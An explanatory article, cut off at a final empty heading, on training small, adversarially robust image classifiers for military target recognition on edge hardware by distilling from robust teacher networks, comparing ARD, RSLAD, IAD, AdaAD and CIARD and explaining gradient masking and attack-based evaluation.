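# Distilling adversarial robustness into compact models for target recognition on edge hardware

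## What problem is robust distillation meant to solve?

Robust distillation trains a small neural network (the student) to resist deliberately altered inputs by having it imitate a larger network (the teacher) that already resists them. Researchers have developed the method mostly on small photographs of animals and vehicles, but the need for it is clearest in target recognition, which means assigning an object in a sensor image to a class, such as a type of vehicle or ship. A target recognition model on a drone or a missile has to fit a small processor, and an opponent has a strong incentive to fool it. Engineers have a decent remedy for each of these problems alone, but the remedies conflict.

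### What the model does, and why it runs on board

Military writing usually shortens automatic target recognition to ATR. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 report from the Washington think tank CSIS, divides ATR into detecting an object, classifying it, and then tracking it. Research on robust distillation deals almost entirely with classification. The model takes in a grid of numbers, three per pixel for a colour photograph, and outputs one score per class. A softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the class with the highest probability is the model's answer.

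Many military images come from synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which forms pictures from radar echoes and therefore works at night and through cloud. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Classifiers for SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Fein-Ashley, Ye and colleagues, 2023) treats recognition in these pictures as ordinary image classification with some extra difficulties. A radar image has a single grey channel, so it carries less information than a colour photograph, and the same vehicle can look different when the radar's frequency, viewing angle or resolution changes. The study resized its images to 88 by 88 pixels, so a classifier for ten vehicle types takes in 7,744 numbers and outputs ten.

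*Onboard AI* (Miller and Lohn, 2023), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives several reasons not to send images to a data centre for a large network to analyse. The round trip takes time, and an opponent can degrade the link, intercept it, or use it to locate the soldier at the other end. If several vehicles depend on one mobile hub, losing that hub leaves all of them without recognition. Jamming by both sides in Ukraine is routinely heavy enough that recognition and tracking have to run onboard, according to CSIS. *Without GPS and constant communication*, a report on drones and missiles from the Ukrainian news agency UNN, adds that a distant operator may be unable to react in the fractions of a second available during the approach to a target.

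The onboard processor therefore limits which networks can be used. It has to do enough calculations per second, hold the network and its intermediate results in working memory, and run on the vehicle's battery. Miller and Lohn illustrate the resulting loss of accuracy with YOLOv7, a family of networks that locate and classify objects. The largest reached about 57% mean average precision, a combined score for both tasks, but needed processors that were too large and used too much power for a small drone. The smallest is 25 times smaller, needs 60 times fewer calculations, and could run on a low-power chip, but it reached 38.7%.

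Those figures are for 2022 hardware and networks, and both have improved since. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* covers a demonstration that the Swedish startup Scaleout Systems described in February 2026. The drone ran the detector YOLOv8 Nano on an onboard computer that hobbyists can buy. The company claims 30 frames per second and about 30 milliseconds of delay, but its engineers still picked the smallest network in the YOLOv8 family.

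### Adversarial examples and how researchers count them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model misclassify it. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines the term formally, using an image *x* that the classifier gets right, a measure of distance between images, and a limit ε. An altered image *z* is an adversarial example if it is still a valid image, lies within distance ε of *x*, and the classifier assigns it a different class from *x*.

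The limit ε is the perturbation budget. In most work on small photographs, it caps the change to any single pixel, usually at 8/255. This means each pixel may move up or down by at most 8 levels on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, about 3% of the range. *ARMOR* (Wickramasinghe, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a study of radar target recognition on small hardware, uses the same value for radar images, on the grounds that people hardly notice such a change while models often fail under it. The budget is best read as a convention for comparing models. It limits changes to the stored pixel values and does not measure what an opponent could physically do to a vehicle or its radar echo.

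Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a named attack and budget. The attack is named because it can miss an adversarial example that exists, in which case the image counts as correctly classified. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value, and a weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is.

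The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It computes which direction of change in each pixel would increase the model's error, moves every pixel a small step in that direction, trims any change that exceeds the budget back to the limit, and repeats. PGD-20 takes 20 such steps. The attacker needs white-box access, which means knowing the network's parameters. This is more plausible for a drone than for a server in a guarded building, because drones fall into enemy hands. CSIS reports that Ukrainian developers encrypt their onboard software because opponents can copy captured hardware within weeks. Encryption slows an opponent down, but a designer would be unwise to rely on it to keep the model secret.

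PGD sometimes misses adversarial examples. Croce and Hein traced many of these failures to a fixed step size and to an error measure that goes flat when a network is extremely confident, which leaves the attack with no direction to follow. They built AutoAttack, which combines two variants of PGD that adjust their own step size, a white-box attack of a different design called FAB, and Square Attack, which needs no access to the network's parameters. In tests on more than 50 published models, AutoAttack lowered the robust accuracy of 13 by more than 10%. Researchers have since adopted it as the common benchmark, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still uses it.

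### Adversarial training

The most dependable defence so far is to attack the network while it learns. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this down as a problem with one optimisation nested inside another:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

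Here θ stands for the network's parameters, *x* for an image from the data 𝒟, *y* for its correct class, δ for the alteration, and *L* for the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The inner part finds the alteration within the budget that raises the current network's loss the most. The outer part adjusts the parameters to minimize this worst-case loss, averaged over the data. In practice, each round of training runs PGD on a batch of images and then updates the network on the altered images instead of the originals.

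The inner search has many separate peaks, so PGD might stop at a poor one. Mądry and colleagues restarted it up to 100,000 times around single images and found that the peaks, though far apart, had nearly the same height, so it mattered little which one PGD reached. This evidence is experimental, not a proof, and AutoAttack later showed that stronger attacks than PGD exist. But adversarial training itself has held up. Croce and Hein, surveying the field three years after the Mądry study, called it one of the few approaches that nobody had defeated.

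Adversarial training greatly improves robustness but can substantially reduce accuracy on clean images. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, an ordinary network in Mądry and colleagues' experiments classified 99.2% of clean images correctly, but only 6.4% after a one-step attack. With adversarial training, the same kind of network reached 89.3% under their strongest PGD attack. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of small colour photographs in ten classes, adversarial training lowered a wide network's clean accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3%, and its accuracy under PGD-20 at the 8/255 budget was 45.8%. Later methods have improved on that 45.8%, but some loss of clean accuracy is still common.

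### Ordinary distillation

Distillation comes from work unrelated to adversarial attacks. *Large Models for Small Devices* (Das, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) lists it among four main ways to fit a model onto a small device. Pruning removes parts of a network, quantization stores its numbers with fewer bits, and tensor decomposition replaces large tables of weights with products of smaller ones. Distillation trains a new, smaller network to reproduce the large one's behaviour.

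*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave distillation its name and its usual form. The student learns to match the teacher's soft label, which is the set of probabilities the trained teacher assigns to all the classes. This contains more information than an ordinary label, which gives only the correct class, because even the small probabilities are informative. In the paper's example, a good network is unlikely to mistake a picture of a BMW for a garbage truck, but far less likely to mistake it for a carrot.

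A confident teacher's soft label can be almost indistinguishable from an ordinary one. The remedy is a temperature *T*, which divides the raw scores *z* before the softmax turns them into probabilities:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Suppose a teacher gives three vehicle classes the scores 6, 3 and 0. At temperature *T* = 1, the probabilities are about 95%, 4.7% and 0.2%. At *T* = 3, they become 66.5%, 24.5% and 9%, and the student can learn from the ranking of the wrong answers. The student trains at the same temperature, often with a smaller loss term for the correct label, and returns to *T* = 1 when deployed.

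On MNIST, the large network of Hinton and colleagues made 67 test errors. A smaller network made 146 when trained without a teacher and 74 when trained to match the large network's soft labels. The teacher had trained on digits shifted by up to two pixels and the student only on unshifted ones, yet the student learned much of what the teacher had learned from the shifts through the soft labels. Robust distillation rests on the hope that tolerance of adversarial perturbations can be transferred in a similar way. The analogy is limited because random shifts are harmless variation, while an attacker searches for the worst case. Most robust methods therefore also train the student on adversarial examples.

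### Where the remedies conflict

Adversarial training tends to need a large network. Mądry and colleagues illustrate why with points on a plane. A straight line may be enough to separate two groups of points, but if each point is surrounded by a square representing all the alterations within the budget, the boundary has to bend around the squares' corners. A more complicated boundary requires more capacity, meaning the complexity of the functions a network can represent, for which the number of parameters is a rough guide. In their MNIST experiments, the smallest networks gave the same class for every image after adversarial training, though the same networks were accurate after ordinary training. Wickramasinghe and colleagues describe the same problem in radar recognition, where adversarial training often calls for wider or deeper networks, which increase the computation needed for each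 classification. They also observe that earlier researchers who shrank radar models had mostly ignored robustness.

Adversarial training also needs many images. Croce and Hein list improvements on plain adversarial training, several of which gain robustness from additional training data. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images that anyone can download, but radar collections of military targets are rare. Fein-Ashley and colleagues attribute this to the sensitivity of the data and the difficulty of acquiring it.

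Military organisations may hold far more data than they publish. CSIS reports that Ukraine's defence ministry has built a large labelled collection of drone footage and lets vetted companies train models on selected parts of it inside a protected environment. Labelling took so much labour that the ministry relied on volunteers and private firms. Even a large archive goes out of date, because opponents change their camouflage and decoys and the models then need fresh images. Many Ukrainian developers deliberately train small models on small datasets, which they can retrain quickly for cheap chips. This suits the pace of the war, but adversarial training generally works better with large models and large datasets.

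Public radar research relies on a few datasets. MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition) contains airborne radar images of military vehicles in ten classes. Fein-Ashley and colleagues list 27,000 training images, but the usual split has about 2,700, so their figure probably includes altered copies. FUSAR-Ship contains ship images from the Chinese radar satellite Gaofen-3.

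Robust distillation is meant to get around both shortages. The teacher can be a network of any size, adversarially trained where processors and power are plentiful, and only the student has to run on board. Soft labels may also help with the shortage of images, because each one carries more information than a class name. Hinton and colleagues tested an extreme case by removing every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected the student's bias against the missing class, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, having learned about 3s only from the probabilities the teacher assigned to "3" for images of other digits. However, the teacher had been trained on thousands of 3s. Recognising a rare target still requires a robust teacher, and there may be no more images for training the teacher than for training the student.

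A student model may perform poorly because it is too small to represent what the teacher has learned. More training images will then help little, and the engineer needs a bigger chip or a better-suited network. The student may instead have been trained on too few images, in which case a bigger chip will not help much and may make performance worse.

An experimenter can isolate the effect of network size by keeping the training images fixed and comparing the teacher, the student, and a copy of the small network that went through adversarial training without a teacher. The teacher's robust accuracy minus the student's is the teacher gap. The student's robust accuracy minus that of the untaught copy is the distillation gain. If the three score 60%, 50% and 47%, the gap is 10 points and the gain is 3, so the student has gained only 3 points of the teacher's 13-point advantage over the untaught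 copy. To isolate the effect of data, the experimenter keeps the student fixed and reduces the number of training images. A drone that must recognise a new target has both a small network and few training images, and an engineer cannot tell from a single robust accuracy figure which of the two to fix.

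## How does a robust teacher train a small student?

The simplest method is ordinary distillation with a robust teacher. Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019) tested this on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*. Some robustness passed to the student, but how much depended heavily on the teacher, and the most robust teacher did not pass on the most robustness.

### Distillation on clean images

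The student was MobileNetV2, which has about 2.3 million parameters. The teachers were ResNet-18, with 11.2 million parameters, and WideResNet-34-10, with 46.2 million. The WideResNet needs about 70 times as many operations as the student to classify one image. One WideResNet was trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises a network when its output on an altered image differs from its output on the original. During distillation the student saw only unaltered photographs. Robust accuracy here means accuracy on images altered by the PGD-20 attack.

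| Teacher | Teacher, clean | Teacher, robust | Student, clean | Student, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary training | 94.75% | 0.0% | 93.53% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial training | 76.54% | 44.46% | 76.86% | 38.21% |
| WideResNet, adversarial training | 84.41% | 45.75% | 92.49% | 5.46% |
| WideResNet, TRADES | 84.92% | 56.61% | 85.6% | 21.69% |

The student of a non-robust teacher was not robust either, which fits the failure of defensive distillation, an older defence that used such teachers. The robust ResNet-18 passed on most of its robustness, although its student was trained without adversarial examples. The two WideResNets were more robust than the ResNet-18 but passed on much less robustness. The student of the adversarially trained WideResNet was more accurate than its teacher on clean images, so it had evidently learned to tell the classes apart without learning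 how the teacher responds to altered images. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, a WideResNet with 28.36% robust accuracy produced a student with 1.30%.

Clean distillation compares the teacher and student only on the training images, so they can agree on those images but disagree on nearby ones. *Faithful Knowledge Distillation* (Lamb, Brunel and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a handwritten digit that a robust teacher and its student both classify as a 3, with similar confidence. After a small perturbation, the teacher still outputs 3 but the student outputs 8.

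Randomly flipping and cropping the training images helps by giving more points at which to compare the student with the teacher. When Goldblum and colleagues left this out, the MobileNetV2 student's robust accuracy fell from 38.21% to 32.05%. Putting 1% of the weight in the training loss on the ordinary class label lowered robust accuracy to 28.36%, and putting 5% on it lowered robust accuracy to 9.65% while raising clean accuracy to 91.58%.

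### Adversarially Robust Distillation

Adversarially Robust Distillation, or ARD, compares the networks at images chosen by an attack. For each batch of training images, it works as follows:

1. Run PGD against the student in its current state. For each image *x* this produces an altered copy *x*′, within the perturbation budget, on which the student does badly.
2. Give the original *x* to the teacher and take its soft label.
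3. Give *x*′ to the student and measure how far its probabilities are from that soft label.
4. Adjust the student's parameters to reduce the distance, and leave the teacher's parameters alone.

The student learns to match its output on the altered image to the teacher's output on the clean one. Goldblum and colleagues ran ten PGD steps of size 2/255 per image and trained for 200 epochs (passes through the training set).

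Write *p*(*x*) for the teacher's probabilities, *q*(*x*) for the student's, and a superscript *T* for probabilities computed at temperature *T*. The loss is then:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\alpha T^2\, \mathrm{KL}\left(p^{T}(x)\,\|\,q_{\theta}^{T}(x')\right) + (1-\alpha)\, L\left(q_{\theta}^{T}(x),\, y\right)\right]$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It multiplies each of the teacher's probabilities by the logarithm of its ratio to the student's and adds up the results:

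$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The sum is zero only when the two networks agree on every class. *L* is the ordinary classification loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the student assigns to the correct class *y*.

The weight α sets the balance between matching the teacher under attack and classifying clean images correctly. At α = 1, the usual setting on CIFAR-10, the clean classification term drops out and the correct label is used only to generate the attack. Lowering α raises clean accuracy but reduces robustness. With the TRADES WideResNet as teacher, α = 1 gave 82.63% clean and 50.42% robust accuracy, α = 0.95 gave 84.7% and 46.28%, and α = 0.70 gave 90.57% and 25.18%.

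Raising the temperature *T* shrinks the gradient, which determines how training updates the parameters. The scores are divided by *T* before the softmax, and the softened probabilities of the two networks are also closer together. The factor *T*² roughly restores the gradient's size. Goldblum and colleagues chose *T* = 30 for CIFAR-10 and *T* = 5 for CIFAR-100, but the choice made little difference on CIFAR-10, where robust accuracy stayed between 48.77% and 50.42% across five temperatures from 1 to 50.

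ARD made the WideResNet usable as a teacher, raising its MobileNetV2 student's robust accuracy from 21.69% with clean distillation to 50.42%. The robust ResNet-18's student improved from 38.21% to 50.22%, above its teacher's 44.46%. Both students also beat a MobileNetV2 adversarially trained without a teacher.

Most of an ARD student's robustness on CIFAR-10 seems to come from training on attacked images, with the robust teacher adding a smaller but useful amount. ARD uses only the teacher's outputs on clean images, so even a teacher with no robustness can be used. A student taught by an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 reached 44.61% robust accuracy, and replacing that teacher with the robust ResNet-18 added 5.6 points.

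Goldblum and colleagues also tried several changes to the method. Matching the student to the teacher's output on the altered image instead of the clean one lowered both clean and robust accuracy. An attack that maximised the KL divergence instead of the classification error lowered clean accuracy without improving robustness. Later researchers nevertheless built successful methods on versions of both ideas.

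### One training step in numbers

Suppose a training image shows a tank, and the three possible classes are tank, armoured carrier and truck. On the clean image the teacher outputs (0.70, 0.25, 0.05). PGD then alters the image until the student outputs (0.40, 0.50, 0.10), so the student would report a carrier. At temperature 1 the divergence is:

$$0.70\ln\frac{0.70}{0.40}+0.25\ln\frac{0.25}{0.50}+0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{0.10}\approx 0.392-0.173-0.035=0.184$$

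Swapping the order of the two networks changes the divergence slightly, to 0.192. *A Comprehensive Survey on Knowledge Distillation* (Mansourian, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2025) puts the teacher first, as here. The papers on robust distillation usually put the student first, probably because PyTorch, the software library that several of these groups used, takes the student's output as its first input, even though it computes the divergence with the teacher first.

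The gradient on each of the student's raw scores is the student's probability minus the target probability. For the soft label this gives (−0.30, +0.25, +0.05). Training moves each score against its gradient, so the tank score goes up and the other two go down. The hard label, (1, 0, 0), gives (−0.60, +0.50, +0.10), which is exactly twice the soft-label gradient because the teacher and student both happen to give a carrier five times the probability of a truck.

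Even in this case, the two labels train the student toward different outputs. Once the student outputs (0.70, 0.25, 0.05) on the altered image, the soft-label gradient is zero, so the scores stop changing. The hard-label gradient is still (−0.30, +0.25, +0.05), and it reaches zero only when the student gives the tank a probability of 1 on the altered image. Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2021) note in *Reliable Adversarial Distillation with Unreliable Teachers* that the hard-label loss is difficult to minimise on complex datasets. It is presumably even harder to minimise with a small network.

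The two gradients can also differ in direction. If the attack had pushed the student to (0.40, 0.10, 0.50), making it report a truck, the soft label would give (−0.30, −0.15, +0.45) and the hard label (−0.60, +0.10, +0.50). The soft label would raise the carrier score, because the teacher gives this tank a 0.25 probability of being a carrier, while the hard label would lower it. Temperature also changes the direction. At *T* = 30, with the factor *T*² included, the soft-label gradient in the original example is about (−0.28, +0.14, +0.14), so the truck score is lowered as much as the carrier score, even though the truck is unlikely.

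If one update moved the student's scores by exactly the soft-label gradient at temperature 1, its output on this altered image would become about (0.53, 0.38, 0.09). The divergence would fall from 0.184 to 0.063, and the student would again classify the image as a tank. In practice, the student uses the same parameters for every image, so an update changes many outputs at once and its effect on any one of them is less precise. The next time this image comes up, PGD searches for a new alteration that works against the updated student.

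### What later methods change

Later methods keep ARD's loop but change the label the student matches, how much it relies on the teacher, or the attack. Zi, Zhao and colleagues (2021) introduced RSLAD (Robust Soft Label Adversarial Distillation) in *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation*. Zhu and colleagues proposed IAD (Introspective Adversarial Distillation), and Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) proposed AdaAD in *Boosting Accuracy and Robustness of Student Models via Adaptive Adversarial Distillation*. More recently, *CIARD* (Lu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Cyclic Iterative Adversarial Robustness Distillation.

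The table leaves out temperatures and puts the target first in every KL term. The weight *w* measures trust in the teacher, *c* is the output of a second, non-robust teacher, and *a*, *b* and *d* are fixed weights.

| Method | The attack maximises | The student minimises |
|---|---|---|
| ARD | L(q(x′), y) | α KL(p(x)‖q(x′)) + (1 − α) L(q(x), y) |
| RSLAD | KL(p(x)‖q(x′)) | α KL(p(x)‖q(x′)) + (1 − α) KL(p(x)‖q(x)) |
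| IAD | L(q(x′), y) | KL(p(x)‖q(x′)) + (1 − w) KL(q(x)‖q(x′)) |
| AdaAD | KL(p(x′)‖q(x′)) | α KL(p(x′)‖q(x′)) + (1 − α) KL(p(x)‖q(x)) |
| CIARD | KL(c(x′)‖q(x′)) | a KL(c(x)‖q(x)) + b KL(p(x′)‖q(x′)) − d Push(c(x′), q(x′)) |

RSLAD replaces the correct class with the teacher's soft label throughout the student's training, including in the attack, to keep the extra information that soft labels carry. The attack now looks for the alteration that moves the student's output furthest from the teacher's output on the clean input. (One equation in the paper omits the alteration from the attack, but this must be a misprint, since the paper's own comparison of methods and Huang and colleagues' restatement both include it.) Zi and colleagues also fix the temperature at 1 because they found it no longer needed adjusting.

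IAD changes the trust in the teacher. As the student improves, the altered images made against it become harder, and Zhu and colleagues found that the teacher classifies fewer and fewer of them correctly. They distinguish three cases. The teacher may be right on both the clean and the altered image, right only on the clean one, or wrong on both. The less reliable the teacher, the more the student should rely on its own answer for the clean image. In practice a single continuous weight covers all three cases. It is the teacher's probability for the correct class on the altered image, raised to a power β:

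$$w = p_y(x')^{\beta}$$

Zhu and colleagues set β = 0.1, which makes the adjustment mild. A teacher that gives the correct class 70% on the altered image gets *w* = 0.96, and one that gives it only 5% still gets *w* = 0.74. In the 5% case, the second term, which pulls the student towards its own answer on the clean image, has a weight of 0.26. The teacher's term keeps its full weight in Zhu and colleagues' algorithm, although Zi and colleagues summarise the method as if *w* reduced it. On CIFAR-10, Zhu and colleagues switch off the second term for the first 60 epochs because the student's answers are still poor.

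The version of IAD in the table is also odd because the student copies the teacher's output on the clean image, so a teacher that fails on the altered image has not necessarily supplied a bad label. In a second version, IAD-II, the student copies the teacher's output on the altered image, so a failure there does give it a bad label. The gains were small. With a ResNet-18 teaching another ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack was 48.05% for ARD and 48.66% for the first version of IAD, while clean accuracy fell from 83.13% to 82.09%.

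AdaAD changes both the attack and the label. The attack searches for the point within the budget where the student and teacher disagree most, and the student learns to match the teacher at that point. Huang and colleagues argue that a fixed label forces the student to give the same answer everywhere around an image, which makes it too smooth and lowers clean accuracy. AdaAD lets the student follow the slight changes in a good teacher's probabilities from point to point.

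This seems to contradict Goldblum and colleagues' finding that the teacher's output on altered images makes a worse label, but the two experiments chose their altered images differently. Goldblum and colleagues searched for images that the student misclassifies, and some of those probably mislead the teacher too. AdaAD searches for images on which the two networks disagree, so it does not favor images where both make the same mistake. *DARD* (Zou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compromises by mixing the teacher's soft labels for the clean and the altered image. Its ResNet-18 student reached 47.75% under AutoAttack, against 45.78% in the paper's own run of ARD, though the paper's loss formula does not give the proportions of the mixture.

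The strongest evidence for Huang and colleagues' argument comes from an experiment in which they raised the perturbation budget in training from 8/255 to 32/255 but kept the test at 8/255. With a WideResNet-34-10 as teacher, AdaAD's ResNet-18 student rose from 50.06% to 52.86% under AutoAttack, above the teacher's own 51.79%, and its clean accuracy hardly changed. Every other method they tried fell below 60% clean accuracy and below 40% under AutoAttack. A small network seems unable to learn to give one fixed answer across such a large region.

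At the normal training budget, the methods differ less, and their ranking depends on who ran the experiment. The figures below are for MobileNetV2 students on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, with each teacher's score in the heading.

| Method | Zi and colleagues, WideResNet-34-10 (53.08%) | Huang and colleagues, WideResNet-34-10 (51.79%) | Huang and colleagues, WideResNet-34-20 (57.71%) |
|---|---|---|---|
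| ARD | 48.34% | 46.48% | 44.04% |
| IAD | 48.40% | 45.66% | 47.11% |
| RSLAD | 50.17% | 47.18% | 46.75% |
| AdaAD | – | 47.97% | 47.66% |

ARD's score varies by more than four points between columns, more than the gap between the best and worst methods in any one column. The teacher and the training schedule evidently matter at least as much as the loss. Zi and colleagues trained RSLAD for 300 epochs but ARD for its original 200, so part of RSLAD's lead may come from longer training. Huang and colleagues trained all the distillation methods for 200 epochs and found a smaller lead with the WideResNet-34-10 teacher. But for a ResNet-18 student of the same teacher, ARD was slightly ahead, at 48.62% to RSLAD's 48.45%.

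AdaAD comes first in both columns where it appears, by 0.8 and 0.55 points, and had the best clean accuracy of the four. But for a ResNet-18 student on CIFAR-100, RSLAD did better, reaching 27.77% against AdaAD's 26.74%. Adding IAD's trust weight to AdaAD raised the accuracy of the MobileNetV2 student taught by the larger WideResNet to 49.29%, but lowered that of the student taught by the smaller one to 46.03%.

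CIARD mainly aims to recover clean accuracy. Like *Enhanced Accuracy and Robustness via Multi-Teacher Adversarial Distillation* (Zhao, 2022), it uses two teachers, an ordinarily trained one for clean images and a robust one for altered images. The attack alters images to maximize the disagreement between the student and the clean teacher. When the clean teacher gets an altered image wrong, the push term rewards the student for moving away from that teacher's answer. After 50 of the 300 epochs, CIARD also starts training the robust teacher on the same altered images, with their correct labels and a very low learning rate, so that it keeps up with the attacks on the student.

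On CIFAR-10, a MobileNetV2 student trained with Lu and colleagues' CIARD reached 89.51% clean accuracy, compared with 83.20% for RSLAD. Under a 20-step PGD attack, its accuracy was 47.67%, 5.6 points below RSLAD's 53.25%. Lu and colleagues present CIARD as an improvement in both clean and robust accuracy, but their headline measure is the average of the two, on which CIARD leads RSLAD by 68.59% to 68.23% despite the loss under attack. They tested several versions of PGD and a short run of Square Attack, but not the full AutoAttack. RSLAD's balance may well be preferable for a target recognition model that is likely to face a deliberate attacker.

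### What the training costs

These methods add computation only during training, but this still matters to developers who have to retrain often. Goldblum and colleagues timed the training of a MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-10 with one RTX 2080 Ti, a consumer graphics card. ARD took 41.06 hours and clean distillation took 5.13. Adversarial training without a teacher took 41.09 hours, so the teacher added practically no time. Nearly all the extra time goes into the attack, since each of its ten steps needs a forward and a backward pass through the student before each parameter update.

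The teacher needs little compute in ARD because it only processes clean images. Its outputs can be computed once and stored, but if training uses random crops and flips, outputs must be stored for every version of each image. One robust teacher can also train many students, so a developer with several types of drone has to adversarially train the teacher only once.

Fast-ARD, a quicker version from the same study, uses each backward pass to compute two gradients, one for altering the image and one for updating the student, and applies both. It repeats this *m* times on the same batch, carries the alteration over from one repeat to the next, and divides the number of epochs by *m*. With *m* = 4, training took 5.15 hours, about the same as clean distillation.

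This speed comes with a large loss of robustness. With the TRADES WideResNet as teacher, the Fast-ARD student reached 37.07% robust accuracy, 13 points less than with full ARD, and slightly higher clean accuracy (83.51% against 82.63%). Clean distillation from the same teacher gave only 21.69% robust accuracy. However, clean distillation from the robust ResNet-18 gave 38.21% in about the same time, although the student's clean accuracy was almost seven points lower than with Fast-ARD. This result contradicts Goldblum and colleagues' claim that the Fast-ARD student is more robust than any MobileNetV2 they trained by clean distillation.

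Running fewer attack steps is a milder way to save training time. Full ARD with four PGD steps per image instead of ten kept 46.49% robust accuracy and raised clean accuracy to 84.28%. Setting α to 0.95 with ten steps gives almost the same balance between robust and clean accuracy, but using four steps should take about half the time, so Goldblum and colleagues recommend it over lowering α.

The later methods differ in how much computation they need from the teacher. RSLAD, like ARD, needs only the teacher's outputs on clean images. IAD also needs one forward pass through the teacher on each altered image to compute the trust weight. AdaAD needs forward and backward passes through the teacher at every step of the attack. Based on Goldblum and colleagues' operation counts, an attack step through both a WideResNet-34-10 and a MobileNetV2 takes about 70 times as many operations as a step through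 the MobileNetV2 alone. CIARD instead runs its attack through the clean teacher, which can be a smaller network, but it must also update the robust teacher for most of the training.

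## How can one tell whether a student is really robust?

When an attack fails against a network, the network may be robust, or the attack may have missed inputs that would fool it. Researchers mistook the second case for the first with defensive distillation, an early method that seemed to stop almost every attack but left the network about as vulnerable as before.

### The rise and fall of defensive distillation

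Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, used distillation to protect a network rather than to shrink it. They trained a network in the ordinary way, except that they divided its scores by a high temperature *T*. They then trained a second network of the same design on the first network's soft labels, at the same temperature. The second network ran at *T* = 1 once deployed. They expected the soft labels to smooth the second network, so that small changes in the pixels would cause only small changes in the output.

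Papernot and colleagues tested defensive distillation with an attack that altered a few influential pixels, by as much as necessary, until the network chose a class the attacker had picked. Distillation cut the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. The gradients that the attack relied on shrank by a factor of up to 10³⁰, and the researchers attributed the improvement to this.

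Within a year, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, broke the defence with a small change to the attack. They rebuilt the MNIST network at *T* = 100, the temperature that had been hardest to attack, and their attack succeeded on 96.4% of images while changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, the same attack succeeded on 86% of images and changed slightly more pixels. Distillation therefore gave no protection against this attack, but the result doesn't show that it made the network weaker, because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks.

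Dividing the scores by 100 during training leads the network to learn scores about 100 times larger, which go into the softmax undivided when the network runs at *T* = 1. Suppose an ordinary network gives three classes the scores 6, 3 and 0, and the second class therefore has a probability of 4.7%. If the scores become 600, 300 and 0, that probability falls to about 10⁻¹³⁰, which rounds to zero in standard single precision. The gradient of the classification loss then also rounds to zero, so the attack has no direction to follow. But the larger scores keep the same order, so the network gives the same answer on every image, including every adversarial example. Carlini and Wagner's main change was to divide the scores by 100 before the softmax, which restores the gradient.

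The attack as originally published used gradients of the raw scores, which do not vanish. Carlini and Wagner explain that it failed because it treated all changes in the scores as equally important. Raising a class's score from −100 to −90 still leaves it with practically no chance of being predicted, while lowering the top score from 10 to 0 can change the predicted class. Larger scores made this error much worse.

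ARD also trains at a high temperature, but it should not inflate the scores in this way. The robust teacher learned its scores at the ordinary temperature, and ARD divides both networks' scores by *T*, so the student matches the teacher when the gaps between its raw scores equal the teacher's. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) make a related point about soft labels in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*. At temperature 1, the ideal gap between two of the student's scores is the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probabilities, whereas a hard label puts no limit on the gap. For example, if the teacher gives a tank 0.70 and an armoured carrier 0.25, the ideal gap is ln(0.70/0.25), or about 1.03.

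### Gradient masking

This is generally called gradient masking, where a network's gradients are of little use for finding adversarial examples. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes several ways a defence can cause it. The gradients can vanish or explode, or vary from run to run because the defence adds randomness to the network or the image. They can also be missing or misleading, so that following them does not increase the error. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) points out that such defences exploit weaknesses in particular attacks and leave the adversarial examples in place.

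Varying the attack often reveals gradient masking. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) lists patterns to expect from a network without it. More attack steps or a larger perturbation budget should raise the attack's success rate, and an attack with an unlimited budget should always succeed. Gradient-based attacks should also do better than gradient-free ones. If a gradient-free attack does better, the gradients are probably misleading.

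However, these checks can miss masking. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) criticises treating a list of five such signs as a sufficient test and gives a counterexample. A failed check is good evidence of masking, but a network that passes them all still needs testing with strong attacks, preferably including some designed for that network.

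Compression can also introduce masking after the student is trained. The survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, 2020) cites a finding that binarized networks, which store each value in a single bit, mask gradients more strongly than full-precision ones. This sometimes makes them look more robust than they are. A developer who compresses a student further to fit a chip should therefore repeat the robustness tests on the final version. One simple check is to make adversarial examples on the full-precision student and run them on the compressed one.

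### Testing with several attacks

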